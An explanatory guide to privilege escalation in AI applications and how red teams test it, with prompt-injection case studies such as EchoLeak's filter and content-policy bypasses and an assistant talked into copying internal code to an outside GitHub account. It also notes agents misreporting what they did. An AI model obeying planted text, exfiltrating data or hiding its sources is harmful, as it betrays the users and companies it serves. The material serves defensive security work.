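# How far an attacker can get from one compromised part of an AI application

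## The parts of an AI application and what counts as escalation

In privilege escalation, someone who controls a small part of a computer system gains control of more of it. Security engineers have long used the term for operating systems and phones, and it now also applies to AI applications. An AI application is a program that sends text to a large language model (a neural network that continues text, and can therefore answer questions or write code) and acts on what the model returns. A foothold is an attacker's first control over any part of such a program, even if it is only the ability to submit a support ticket that a model will later read.

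What an attacker can do with a foothold depends on what the developer has connected to the model. An attacker who manipulates a chatbot with no connections gets odd replies in his own chat window. Many applications now contain agents, which are language models that carry out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. An attacker who manipulates an agent may be able to use it to send email, change records or run code.

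### What an AI application consists of

A hypothetical company has two agents. Its support agent reads tickets that anyone can submit through a public web form, queries a customer database and writes notes to a shared file. Its engineering agent reads the notes and runs code to track down faults. The code runs on a machine that also holds a credential for the company's cloud account. An application like this can have eight parts, and an attacker gains something different from each.

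| Part | What it does | What control of it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in text and produces text, including requests to call tools | Altering the model itself influences every session; supplying some of its input influences only the sessions that include that input |
| System prompt | Holds the developer's standing instructions, which come ahead of each conversation | Influence over every conversation; reading it may reveal the application's rules and the names of its tools |
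| Orchestrating code | Assembles the model's input and carries out the tool calls in its output | Everything the application may do, with or without the model |
| Tools | Functions or services the model can call, such as search, email or code execution | The arguments of each call, the text that goes back to the model, and whatever access the tool itself holds |
| Retrieval store | A collection of documents that the application searches and puts before the model | A way to put text before the model whenever a question matches it |
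| Memory | Text that an agent saves from one session and reads in later ones | Influence that outlasts the session |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens that other services accept as proof of authority | Direct use of those services, without the model |
| Host | The machine or container on which code runs | Its files, its network connections and any credentials on it |

The model can query the database only by writing a request, which the orchestrating code runs with the application's own credential. Anyone who can steer the model's text can therefore cause actions he has no permission to take, as long as the code carries out the requests. An attacker who controls only the retrieval store, the memory or the system prompt has to go through the model and depends on how it responds, while one who has stolen a credential can use it directly.

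*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. It defines an agent as a language model, a set of tools and a memory. The agent takes as input a user's query, a tool's result or a document from a retrieval store. It produces a written reply and a set of "invocation actions", each of which is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent. The results become new input, and the round ends when no agent issues a further action.

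### Why planted text works

The easiest way to steer a model is prompt injection, in which the model takes text as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the name in September 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms by the attacker's relation to the victim. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the application fetches it while doing an innocent task for the user, who is the victim. One planted document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Images and audio can also carry instructions if the model accepts those inputs.

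An attack through a ticket at the invented company is a borderline case between direct and indirect. The attacker writes to the company, but the support agent receives the ticket as material to process on the company's behalf, so the attack counts as indirect.

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program inserts text from a web form directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of the command language can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains.

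Language models have no such cure, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The developer's instructions and the stranger's text enter the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process language. The model uses all of them in the same way, to predict the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the system to approve him. That line arrives in the same stream as the recruiter's instruction to score. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field, that once an application has combined its sources into a single context, the model has no dependable record of who wrote which part or with what authority.

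Developers try to prevent prompt injection by marking off untrusted passages with tags, training models to rank the developer's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in the data, and screening input with detectors. David C accepts that some of this makes attacks harder. But he argues that every such measure relies on a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not enforce, and that a filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. His argument is about how models work, so it bears on whether anyone can guarantee protection. Only testing can establish how often injections succeed against a particular model.

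He concludes that an injection into a model with tools may do as much damage as the attacker could do if given those tools.

### Privilege, blast radius and the confused deputy

The terms horizontal and vertical escalation come from ordinary computer security. On a shared Unix machine, a user who exploits a bug to gain access to another ordinary user's files has escalated horizontally. A user who becomes root, the account with full control, has escalated vertically. At the invented company, a customer whose ticket makes the support agent disclose another customer's record has escalated horizontally. A customer whose ticket leads to the cloud credential, by any route, has escalated vertically.

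Lateral movement is escalation from one component, agent, user or system to another. It may or may not raise the attacker's privileges. Ordinary malware moves by breaking into machines over a network or stealing passwords. Brodt and colleagues point out that planted text instead moves through connections the application already has, such as a shared data store or a messaging channel. For example, an email assistant that copies planted text into an outgoing message delivers it to the recipient's assistant.

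A part's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or stop by starting from that part. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly, and explains that a user may be able to gain access to objects outside it. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could reach a file, one has to check whether he may open it, then whether he may change its permissions, then whether he may change who may change them, and so on. In an AI application, one also has to trace where text goes. The public has no account on the engineering agent's machine, but it can write tickets, and their text may end up in notes that the agent reads.

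The same paper states the rule of least privilege: each program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. It is hard to apply to agents because their job changes with every request. The support agent needs only one customer's record to answer a ticket, but the developer has to grant permissions before any ticket arrives, and it is more convenient to grant access to the whole table.

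Least privilege also doesn't stop a program from using its own permissions to do something its user isn't allowed to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this problem with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

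In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given write. He called it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. A tighter permission would have protected the billing file, but the compiler would still have needed to write to its statistics file, and a user could have named that file as the destination for debugging output. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its use. A user who wants debugging output must supply a ticket for the destination file, so he can't send the output to a file he has no ticket for.

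An agent that uses tools is the same kind of deputy. Ji and colleagues show this with a household assistant. The user installs a third-party web-search agent whose hidden system prompt contains an instruction to ask for the front door to be opened before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it broadcasts the request to the other agents, and the smart-lock agent, which the household trusts, unlocks the door. The same thing happened when a benign search agent retrieved planted text.

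David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy could repair the Tymshare compiler by having its code specify whose authority to use for each write. In an agent, however, the model decides what to request, and planted text can steer the model. A check that holds regardless of the text has to be in the code around the model.

### Two definitions of escalation

Researchers do not agree on what escalation means once a model is involved, and the difference changes which attacks they count. Ji and colleagues start from least privilege. For a user's query *q*, let T_q be the minimal set of invocation actions needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates if it ever issues an action outside that set:

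∃ S_i, a ∈ A, τ_a ∈ T_a ∈ 𝒯_i : τ_a ∉ T_q

Here S_i is the state of the system at step *i* of a round, *a* is one of the agents in the set A, T_a is the set of actions that agent issues in that state, 𝒯_i collects those sets for all agents, and τ_a is a single action. The formula holds when, at some step, some agent takes an action that the user's request did not require. The arguments of a call count as part of the action, so a call to the right tool with the wrong recipient falls outside T_q. Written replies do not count, because the formula covers only tool calls and messages between agents.

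T_q comes from what the paper calls an oracle. T_q usually cannot be written out in advance, so the same researchers' defence, SEAgent, uses rules about information flow instead. The researchers also assume that tools come from a trusted source, so they do not consider compromised plugins.

Brodt and colleagues argue that privilege lies in the model, where there are no user accounts in the usual sense. The attacker has to overcome the model's training to refuse certain requests and any prohibitions in the system prompt. Under this view, privilege escalation is jailbreaking, meaning any technique that gets a model past those constraints. It is the second of their seven stages of an attack, after the injection that gets the attacker's text into the model's input.

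The two definitions give different results for a case that Ji and colleagues tested. A homeowner tells an assistant to grant door access to his daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. The assistant runs under CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls using only the owner's request. A guest has inserted text into the message that replaces the daughter's ID with his own. The assistant makes exactly the two calls it had planned, reading the message and granting access, but it gives the door access to the guest.

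By the formula this is plainly escalation, since T_q contains a grant for the daughter's ID and none for the guest's. By the jailbreaking definition it is hard to find any escalation, because the owner wanted access to be granted, and Brodt and colleagues accept that injection alone may be enough when it asks for something the model would do anyway. But the guest's text also told the model to forget what came before, and they list overridden instructions under privilege escalation in their table of incidents. A message that only supplied a false ID would show more clearly that the two definitions disagree.

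The two definitions disagree in the opposite direction when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing. Cursing is one of Brodt and colleagues' examples of a capability that training withholds, so the user has escalated under their definition. Ji and colleagues' formula doesn't count this as escalation, because the chatbot only wrote a reply.

Neither baseline fully measures what an attacker gains. If the guest himself asks the assistant to open the door, his request requires opening it, so the formula, taken literally, yields no escalation, even though its proponents include malicious users in their list of attackers. The jailbreaking definition is hard to apply to an agent that nobody told to keep customers' records separate, because that agent has nothing to refuse.

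The foothold is a better baseline for testing. From here on, escalation means gaining the ability to do something that the foothold did not itself grant. The guest could only leave messages at first and can now open the door, so he has escalated, regardless of how his text affected the model. The user who got the chatbot to swear has not escalated, because he could have typed the same words himself. A jailbreak that gets an agent to run a tool for the attacker counts as escalation if the attacker could not already run that tool. This baseline is also more practical, because a tester can write down at the start what a foothold grants, whereas T_q depends on a request that no user has made yet.

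### From a public ticket to a cloud credential

We can now draw the invented company's system as a set of arrows, each pointing from one part to another that it can influence or use.

1. **Public form to ticket queue.** Anyone can write a ticket. This is the foothold.
2. **Ticket to support agent.** The agent takes the ticket's text into its input.
3. **Support agent to customer database.** The agent queries records with the application's credential. This arrow is a side branch, and the path to the cloud does not need it.
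4. **Support agent to shared notes.** The agent writes up the ticket for colleagues.
5. **Shared notes to engineering agent.** The second agent takes the notes into its input.
6. **Engineering agent to host.** The agent runs code.
7. **Host to cloud credential.** Code on the host can read the credential.

The company intended every one of these arrows, and the path doesn't depend on a software bug. But in sequence, the arrows let strangers reach the cloud account, which nobody decided to allow. A review of either agent alone could miss this.

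Some arrows are more dependable for an attacker than others. The second and fifth may fail because they require a model to act on planted text, or at least to pass it on. Once the attacker's code runs on the host, reading the credential is an ordinary file operation. An attacker who starts out able to edit the shared notes skips the first four arrows and has to manipulate only one model instead of two. This attacker's path has no arrow to the customer database, but the cloud credential may well give access to it.

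A tester who controls any one of these parts asks whether its access can be raised and what else it touches. The support agent's database account may give the tester more access immediately, if it turns out to have permission to write as well as read. The shared notes are a text file with no permissions to raise, but they give the tester a direct route to the engineering agent.

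## How a red team tests what one compromised part can reach

A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could do. To measure how far a compromise can spread, the team starts from one part of the application and follows its connections to other parts.

Two published guides cover this kind of test for AI applications. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, consists largely of checklists. A guide to testing agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a few short steps for each test (Huang, 2025). A team still has to supply the order of work and most of the practical detail, which it can take from ordinary penetration testing.

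### Agreeing what to attack and when to stop

OWASP recommends that every engagement have clear objectives, explicit success criteria and a precise scope that names what is off limits. An objective such as "find out whether someone who can submit a ticket can obtain the cloud credential" has a yes or no answer, whereas "test the support agent's security" gives the team no way to know when it has finished.

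The owner's fears aren't always a good guide to a red team's objectives. The March edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describes a company whose leaders worried that attackers would steal their model or poison its training data. The application called another company's model over the internet, so the company had no model to steal or training data to poison.

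The team and the owner also agree on rules of engagement. OWASP's list for these includes approved tools, lines of communication, data handling, emergency procedures and the ability to roll back changes. The rules should also include stop conditions. For example, the team might halt and call a named person if a real customer's data appears, an action reaches another company's system, or there are signs of a genuine intruder.

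Agents make stop conditions harder to enforce. In an ordinary test, the tester types each command and can stop at any point. When he plants text for an agent, the agent may make several tool calls before he has read the result of the first. Somebody at the company therefore needs a switch that cuts off the agent's tools, and the team should test that switch first.

### Listing the parts and drawing the graph

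Next, the team lists the application's components, the identity each one runs under and what that identity is allowed to do. An identity is any account that a service recognises, including one that belongs to a program. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) advises companies to find out which non-human identities exist, what created them and what they can access. Van Tuyl, who runs consulting services at the security-testing firm SpecterOps, says most teams underestimate how much access these identities accumulate.

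The owner often can't supply this list. Mandiant found that registers of applications and the relationships between them generally didn't exist for AI projects. Testers can fill some of the gap by asking the agent. In one engagement, Mandiant's testers asked an agent for a detailed list of its tools, scripts and interfaces. An attacker who gets an answer to that question has mapped the agent's connections without probing for flaws. A tester should check the answer against the configuration, because a model can list a tool that doesn't exist or leave one out.

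The team then turns the list into an access graph, in which each node is a component and each arrow shows that one component can use or influence another. The seven arrows from the public form to the cloud credential are a small example. Some arrows stand for authority, such as the host's ability to read the credential, and the team can find these in permission settings. Others stand for text that enters a model's input, such as the notes that the engineering agent reads. To find these, the team has to read the code that assembles each model's input, because permission settings may show that the agent can open the file but not that strangers' words end up in it.

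Tool calls usually need an arrow in each direction. When the support agent queries the customer database, the text of the records is added to the model's input. If customers can edit their own names and addresses, they can send text to the agent through the database as well as through a ticket.

Once the graph exists, a simple search gives an upper limit on the damage. Let *R(f)* be the set of components that can be reached from a foothold *f* by following arrows. If the graph is complete, the blast radius of *f* lies within *R(f)*, and it is usually smaller because some of the steps fail when somebody tries them. At the invented company, *R*(public form) contains every component. *R*(shared notes) contains the engineering agent, the host and the credential, plus the customer database if the credential opens it. The team can find out whether it does by reading the cloud account's permissions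 before attacking anything.

The search also shows where to spend time. Every path from the public form to the credential includes the arrow from the notes to the engineering agent, so removing that arrow would cut them all.

Forgetting an arrow is the dangerous kind of mistake because it makes *R(f)* too small. Mandiant's testers found a forgotten arrow in a customer's chatbot. They typed in some web code, and the chatbot cleaned it properly before showing it in the conversation, so anyone who had mapped only the conversation would have judged the input safe. But the application's log kept the original code. When the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, it loaded the code into a browser running in the background, which gave them unauthorised access to other cloud resources that the application used.

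### Granting the foothold or winning it

Testers can gain a foothold as an attacker would, or the owner can give it to them. In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with the foothold and look only for what they can reach from it. In a grey-box test, they have some inside knowledge but still have to get in. OWASP suggests that either kind of test may yield more than a purely external attack when an application is deeply integrated into a company's business processes.

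The team learns more this way in the same time. If it spends two weeks failing to get an injection past the support agent, it still knows nothing about the engineering agent's host. And the support agent's resistance may not last, because another attacker may find better wording or the company may change models.

Attackers may also get in without using injection. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant describes several engagements in which his testers gained initial access by tricking people (social engineering). They then used the company's own authorised AI to carry out the rest of the attack, including stealing data and changing policies. A test that counted only successful injections would have missed these attacks.

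To grant control of an agent, the team can put a test instruction directly into the agent's input, as if it had arrived in a ticket, and watch what the model does. It can also take the model's place and send the orchestrating code any tool calls it chooses. The second method shows everything that any injection could make the agent do, which is the worst case for that agent.

Testers still need to gain some footholds themselves, because only a real attempt can show how hard entry is and whether anyone at the company notices. It makes sense to test entry separately, with repeated attempts because a model's responses vary, and to give testers the foothold for everything beyond it. Huang recommends trying agents with different levels of privilege for the granted footholds.

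### Trying each arrow with harmless evidence

The team tries every outgoing arrow from the foothold. It needs proof that an arrow works, but it shouldn't collect real customers' data or use real keys to prove it. It can use several standard substitutes instead.

A marker record is an invented entry, such as a customer with a random string for a name. If the string turns up in another customer's conversation, the team has shown that records leak without exposing a real person's record. Marker text does the same for messages: the tester puts a random string in a ticket and looks for it in the shared notes, then in the engineering agent's input. The string has to be random so that a model couldn't have produced it by chance.

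A decoy credential is a key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. The red team puts it where the real key would be. It proves only that an attacker could take the key, so the team has to check the cloud account's permission settings to work out what the real key opens.

A tenant is one customer's separate space in a service that many customers share. To test whether an attacker can cross from one tenant to another, the team creates two test tenants and tries to reach the second from the first. The result holds for real customers only if the test tenants have the same permissions as real customers' tenants.

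The evidence should come from the system the compromised part was trying to reach. The file system and the database's log are more reliable than the agent's own report, because an agent may say that it has written a file when it hasn't, or that it has refused a request after carrying out half of it.

For an arrow that passes through a model, the team should record whether the text arrived, whether the model acted on it, and whether the surrounding code carried out the resulting call. Code that rejected the call because the agent lacked permission will reject the same call tomorrow, but a model that declined may comply on the next attempt or after an upgrade. The report should not mark both cases as "blocked", because the difference between them matters most to the owner.

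The team also compares its own timeline with the company's alerts. If an injection attempt should have raised an alert but didn't, OWASP treats that as a crucial finding in its own right. Mandiant suggests watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. Each call may look normal on its own, so a company that checks calls one at a time can miss the pattern.

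### Cleaning up, reporting and testing again

Clean-up takes more care than in an ordinary test, because planted text can keep working after the testers leave. At Mandiant's client, for example, the code in the log did nothing until somebody asked for a summary. Searching for the marker string finds exact copies in notes, logs, memory and retrieval stores, but misses any summary in which a model kept the instruction and dropped the string. Restoring those stores from a copy the team made before the test is more reliable.

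OWASP recommends that the report give the test case, the evidence, the impact and a specific remedy for each finding. Failed attempts to get from one part to another also belong in the report, with the control that stopped each one, so that nobody later removes that control as unnecessary.

OWASP lists retesting after repairs as a separate activity, with its own report. Arrows that depend on a model's response also need retesting when the company changes the model, even if the permissions haven't changed.

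### The checks in the published guides

The "Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius" section of Huang's guide has seven tests. The right-hand column below applies each one to the invented company.

| Test | What the testers do | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure simulation | Plant a simulated weakness, such as a stolen credential, in a low-privilege agent; track what spreads, whether privileges hold and whether critical work continues | Take over the support agent and watch whether the engineering agent's behaviour changes |
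| Cross-system exploitation | Use the agent's credentials and roles on connected systems; forge or hijack messages between agents | Try the support agent's database account on other services; write a note in an engineer's name |
| Impact amplification | Send malicious commands through channels the agent may legitimately use; check whether unusual volume triggers alerts or limits and whether the agent restricts itself | Request one marker record through the support agent, then a thousand |
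| Blast radius limitation | Breach an agent and try unrelated systems and data; submit malformed inputs and unauthorised actions | From the host, try an internal system that fault-finding never needs |
| Monitoring and detection | Create artificial anomalies; run a chain of attacks and look for an alert at each stage; match up logs from different agents | See whether staff can trace the use of a decoy credential back to the ticket |
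| Containment | Simulate a compromise, isolate the agent, then restore it and watch how it behaves | Isolate the support agent and check what happens to the notes it has already written |
| Security barrier validation | Attempt unauthorised access from one agent to another system; forge messages; look for gaps in the boundaries | Find out whether anything verifies who wrote a note |

Some of these tests overlap. Two of them involve forged messages between agents, for instance, so one run can serve both. The detection and containment tests add the most to an access graph, since a graph doesn't show whether anyone would notice an attack or be able to end it. The containment test is particularly useful here because isolating the support agent leaves its notes in the shared file, where the engineering agent can still read them.

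The check on whether a compromised agent restricts itself is weaker. The attacker may control the model that is supposed to hold back, so passing is reassuring only if the code around the model enforces the limit. Huang also includes a test for shared knowledge bases, in which testers change an entry and watch it spread to the agents that use it. This test covers almost exactly the path shown by the arrow from the shared notes to the engineering agent.

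OWASP divides its checklists into four phases, covering the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour in use. The system checklist includes "Risk Propagation Assessment", which covers cascading errors, failure paths, interactions between services, the spread of contaminated data, persistent bad states, failed recovery and downstream effects. The implementation checklist covers multi-tool attack chains and tests of each tool's access limits. A team that splits the work by phase could test each tool in one exercise and the flow of data in another, but never run an attack chain that involves both. An access graph isn't divided into phases, so using one makes this gap less likely.

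Errors can also spread along these arrows without an attacker. OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications, published in December 2025, includes cascading failures, which Tenable (2025) summarizes as one error or false signal passing through linked agents and doing more damage as it goes. An early draft of that entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, lists a hallucination as a possible starting point, along with malicious input, a corrupted tool and compromised memory. If the support agent invents a fault and writes it in the notes, the engineering agent may act on it and run damaging code. A tester can cover this case by leaving a false note that contains no instructions.

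The same Top 10 has a separate entry for identity and privilege abuse. Palo Alto Networks summarises it as escalation and impersonation through cached credentials, inherited roles, and permissions that one agent unintentionally passes to another. This is closer than a cascade to escalation as a red team tests it, because it gives someone a new ability, while a cascade can do great damage without doing so.

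Testers can name what they find using ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's goal at each stage. ATLAS reached 16 tactics in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Privilege escalation and lateral movement are separate tactics.

The catalogue has become more useful for testing agents over the past year. Entries in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include taking credentials from an agent's configuration, discovering its tool definitions and sending data out through its tool calls. A release in February 2026 added "Escape to Host", according to *MITRE Corporation*, an unofficial profile of the organisation. MITRE (2026) has also started writing playbooks for imitating such attacks, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against company chatbots. Shared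 labels let a company compare one year's report with the next, but they don't show which arrows exist in a particular application.

### An assistant that copied out its company's code

In one of Mandiant's tests, the path consisted entirely of permissions that the company had granted. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the test, as reported in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

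The target was an internal assistant that managed code repositories and the automated pipelines that build and release software. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting website. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the outside account. Nothing stopped it, because the company had approved GitHub as a destination.

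The testers' story was true, but a thief could have told the same one. The foothold was the ability to give the assistant instructions. Someone who could already read the repositories would gain a way to get the code out past the network controls, and someone who couldn't would also gain access to the code.

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy would have fixed only half of this problem. He wanted users to supply their own authority for the place a program writes to, and the testers did so with their token. But the assistant used its own access to read the repositories, without checking who had asked.

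As this case shows, GitHub needs at least two nodes in the graph, because the approved domain contains everyone else's accounts as well as the company's own. A company that keeps its code there might well draw a single node and consider it all its own. A control that checks only the domain name treats both kinds of account the same. In ATLAS terms, the last step is exfiltration through an agent's tool call.

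### How much of this is ordinary security testing

Van Tuyl argues that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar failures in managing identity and access. Few companies build their own models; most connect someone else's to email, documents, ticket systems and cloud services. In their hurry, they stop limiting permissions and reviewing them before release. An attacker can then work much as before, compromising an identity, finding out what it can access, stealing a token, moving to the next system and repeating the process. In his view, AI has mainly made these failures more damaging, because the systems combine so much access in one place.

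Mandiant's findings from 2025 largely fit this. In several tests, an AI interface such as a chatbot's order lookup had an SQL injection flaw. In another test, the testers made an agent's tool send requests for them and recovered the key the agent used to read sensitive service tickets. Kutscher mentions a financial company whose AI exchanged unencrypted data with the browser. Neither firm counts its findings by type, and both sell security testing, so "most" rests on consultants' experience. Still, two firms with separate clients report the same pattern, which gives the claim some support.

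Some of these familiar flaws matter much more when an agent is present. Mandiant's testers found they could edit another user's profile by changing a user ID, an old flaw in web applications. In an ordinary application they might have vandalised the profile, but here they stored an instruction in it that made the agent email them the user's private data every time he logged in.

Van Tuyl accepts that prompt injection is new and needs different methods. He compares it to social engineering, because the tester has to find the words that get the system to comply. The same words may work once and fail the next time, so he tells testers to log inputs and outputs, retry each attack and note the conditions under which it worked. A tester who expects a flaw to behave the same way every time could wrongly cross an arrow off the graph after one failed attempt.

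The repository case supports both positions. A review of the assistant's identity would have shown that it could read sensitive code and send data to GitHub, but not that a story about a security test was enough to make it do both.

The access review seems the better place to start when deciding what to repair, because its results don't depend on how an attack is worded and still hold if the model changes. Testing with AI-specific attacks becomes essential when the company relies on the model to refuse. Sometimes the company has little choice, as with an assistant that manages repositories and so has to be able to read them.

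### A test plan for the invented company

The plan below is for a copy of the system with the same permissions as the real one.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether anyone who can submit a ticket can obtain the cloud credential or another customer's record |
| In scope | Ticket form and queue, both agents, customer database, shared notes, host, and the permissions of the cloud credential |
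| Off limits | Real customers' records, use of the real credential, other companies' systems, attacks on staff |
| Stop if | Real customer data appears, an agent contacts an address outside the test, or the switch for its tools fails |
| Prepare | Two test customers with marker records, a decoy credential in place of the real one, random marker strings, and saved copies of the notes, database and host |

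The team then carries out five runs. The owner grants the starting footholds for the middle three, so the team can do those even if the first run fails.

| Foothold | What the team tries | Proof that it worked | What should stop or detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ticket, won | Get the support agent to copy a marker string into the notes, in repeated attempts | The string is in the file | Handling of untrusted tickets; an alert on the attempt |
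| Support agent, granted | While handling one test customer's ticket, read and then change the other's record | The database log contains the read or the change | A database permission limited to the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Shared notes, granted | Leave a note that asks the engineering agent to create an empty file on the host | The file exists | A check on the note's origin; human approval before code runs |
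| Host, granted | Using the engineering agent's account, read the decoy credential and try an unrelated test server | The decoy's alarm or the server's log | No credential within the agent's reach; network limits |
| Public ticket, won | Attempt the whole path to the decoy without warning the monitoring staff | The decoy's alarm | An alert at each stage; staff isolate both agents and the notes |

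At the end, the team searches for leftover markers, restores the saved copies, and removes the decoy and the test customers. After the repairs, it repeats every run that succeeded. It also repeats the ticket and notes runs whenever the company changes either model.

Which runs succeed matters more than how many. If the ticket runs fail but the notes run and the host run succeed, only the support agent's behaviour keeps the public out of the cloud account. If the team has only a day, it should start with the host, because if the engineering agent's account can't read or use the credential, every path to it on the graph is closed, whatever either model does with a ticket.

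## From injected text to the tools an assistant may use

The shortest route from a foothold to something valuable goes through a single agent and requires no stolen password. The attacker controls only some text, but if that text steers the assistant, he can use its permissions to search, read and send without having them himself.

The application fetches the attacker's text and adds it to the model's input. The model treats the text as an instruction and requests a tool call that the application is allowed to make, such as a mailbox search. The result then leaves through a channel that the application is also allowed to use, such as email. Each step would pass an access check on its own, because the assistant has permission to read the text, run the search and send the email.

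This is the confused deputy problem in a single agent. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) compares the model to a setuid program, a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter which user starts it. Programmers try to keep setuid programs small and make them reject unexpected input. A developer can't easily do the same with a model, because people use it to handle requests that nobody wrote code for.

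### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world.

An agent is fairly safe if it has only two of these three abilities: reading strangers' messages, accessing private records, and contacting people outside, for example by email. If it can't contact anyone outside, it may look up a record at a stranger's request, but the stranger never sees the result. If it reads nothing from outside, a stranger has no way to instruct it. If it can't access private records, it has no private data to leak.

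Companies often grant these permissions one at a time, for separate reasons, and whoever approves the third may not know about the other two. Willison thinks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers, adds to the problem because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Even an honest supplier doesn't control which other tools users combine with its own.

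The outward channel is the easiest condition to overlook. Any tool that can make a web request can serve as one, including a tool that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a 2025 case in which a poisoned web page led Google's Antigravity programming tool to collect credentials and send them out by browsing to a malicious site.

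The invented company's support agent meets two of the conditions, since it reads public tickets and queries the customer database. It may also meet the third, an outward channel, even though it writes only to the shared notes, which the public can't read. If the company lets the agent reply to tickets, those replies are an outward channel. If staff read the notes in a web page that loads images, the page is one too. The engineering agent also reads the notes, and it can run code on a machine that may have an internet connection. A tester therefore has to look for the three conditions across the whole access graph, because an agent that doesn't meet one by itself may meet it through another part of the application.

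Willison's conditions cover only theft. To change or delete something, an attacker needs only a way to get text to the agent and a tool that can make the change. If the support agent's database account has write access, a ticket might get the agent to change another customer's delivery address, and no data has to leave the company.

### The email that made Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history. Ravia's team at the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider with no access to a company's Copilot could get it to send them internal data by sending one email to an employee who used it. Most of the team's work went into getting past Microsoft's safeguards.

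The email first had to turn up in Copilot's search, which retrieves material relevant to the employee's question, so an email about a single subject would rarely appear. The team wrote a long email with many sections, headed each one as a guide to something staff might ask about, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the instructions in every section. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

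Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. It missed this email because the instructions were worded for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Once the email was in the model's input, no safeguard separated it from the internal data also there. The email contained a request for the most sensitive information available, and Ravia regards the ability of outside text to reach internal data as the core of the attack.

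Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the data had to leave through its answer. A web address can carry data because a request sends the server the whole address, including anything added to the end. The second safeguard removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It caught links written the usual way in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this point the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

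An image needs no click, because the browser fetches it as soon as the answer appears. The same variant got image addresses past the filter, but the third safeguard, a content security policy, blocked them. The policy listed the sites from which the page could load images, which included many of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's site. The team found a preview service in Microsoft Teams that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted an approved Microsoft site, which passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

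Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, and a strange email among them might have alerted the employee. To avoid this, the team asked the "recipient" not to refer to the email, citing compliance reasons.

Security researchers call the attack zero-click, although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could get only what was in the model's input, such as the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched, so the damage depended partly on what the employee was working on.

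Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attack on customers and scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. The second change protects more because it removes the untrusted text itself, but it also makes Copilot less useful to anyone whose work arrives by email.

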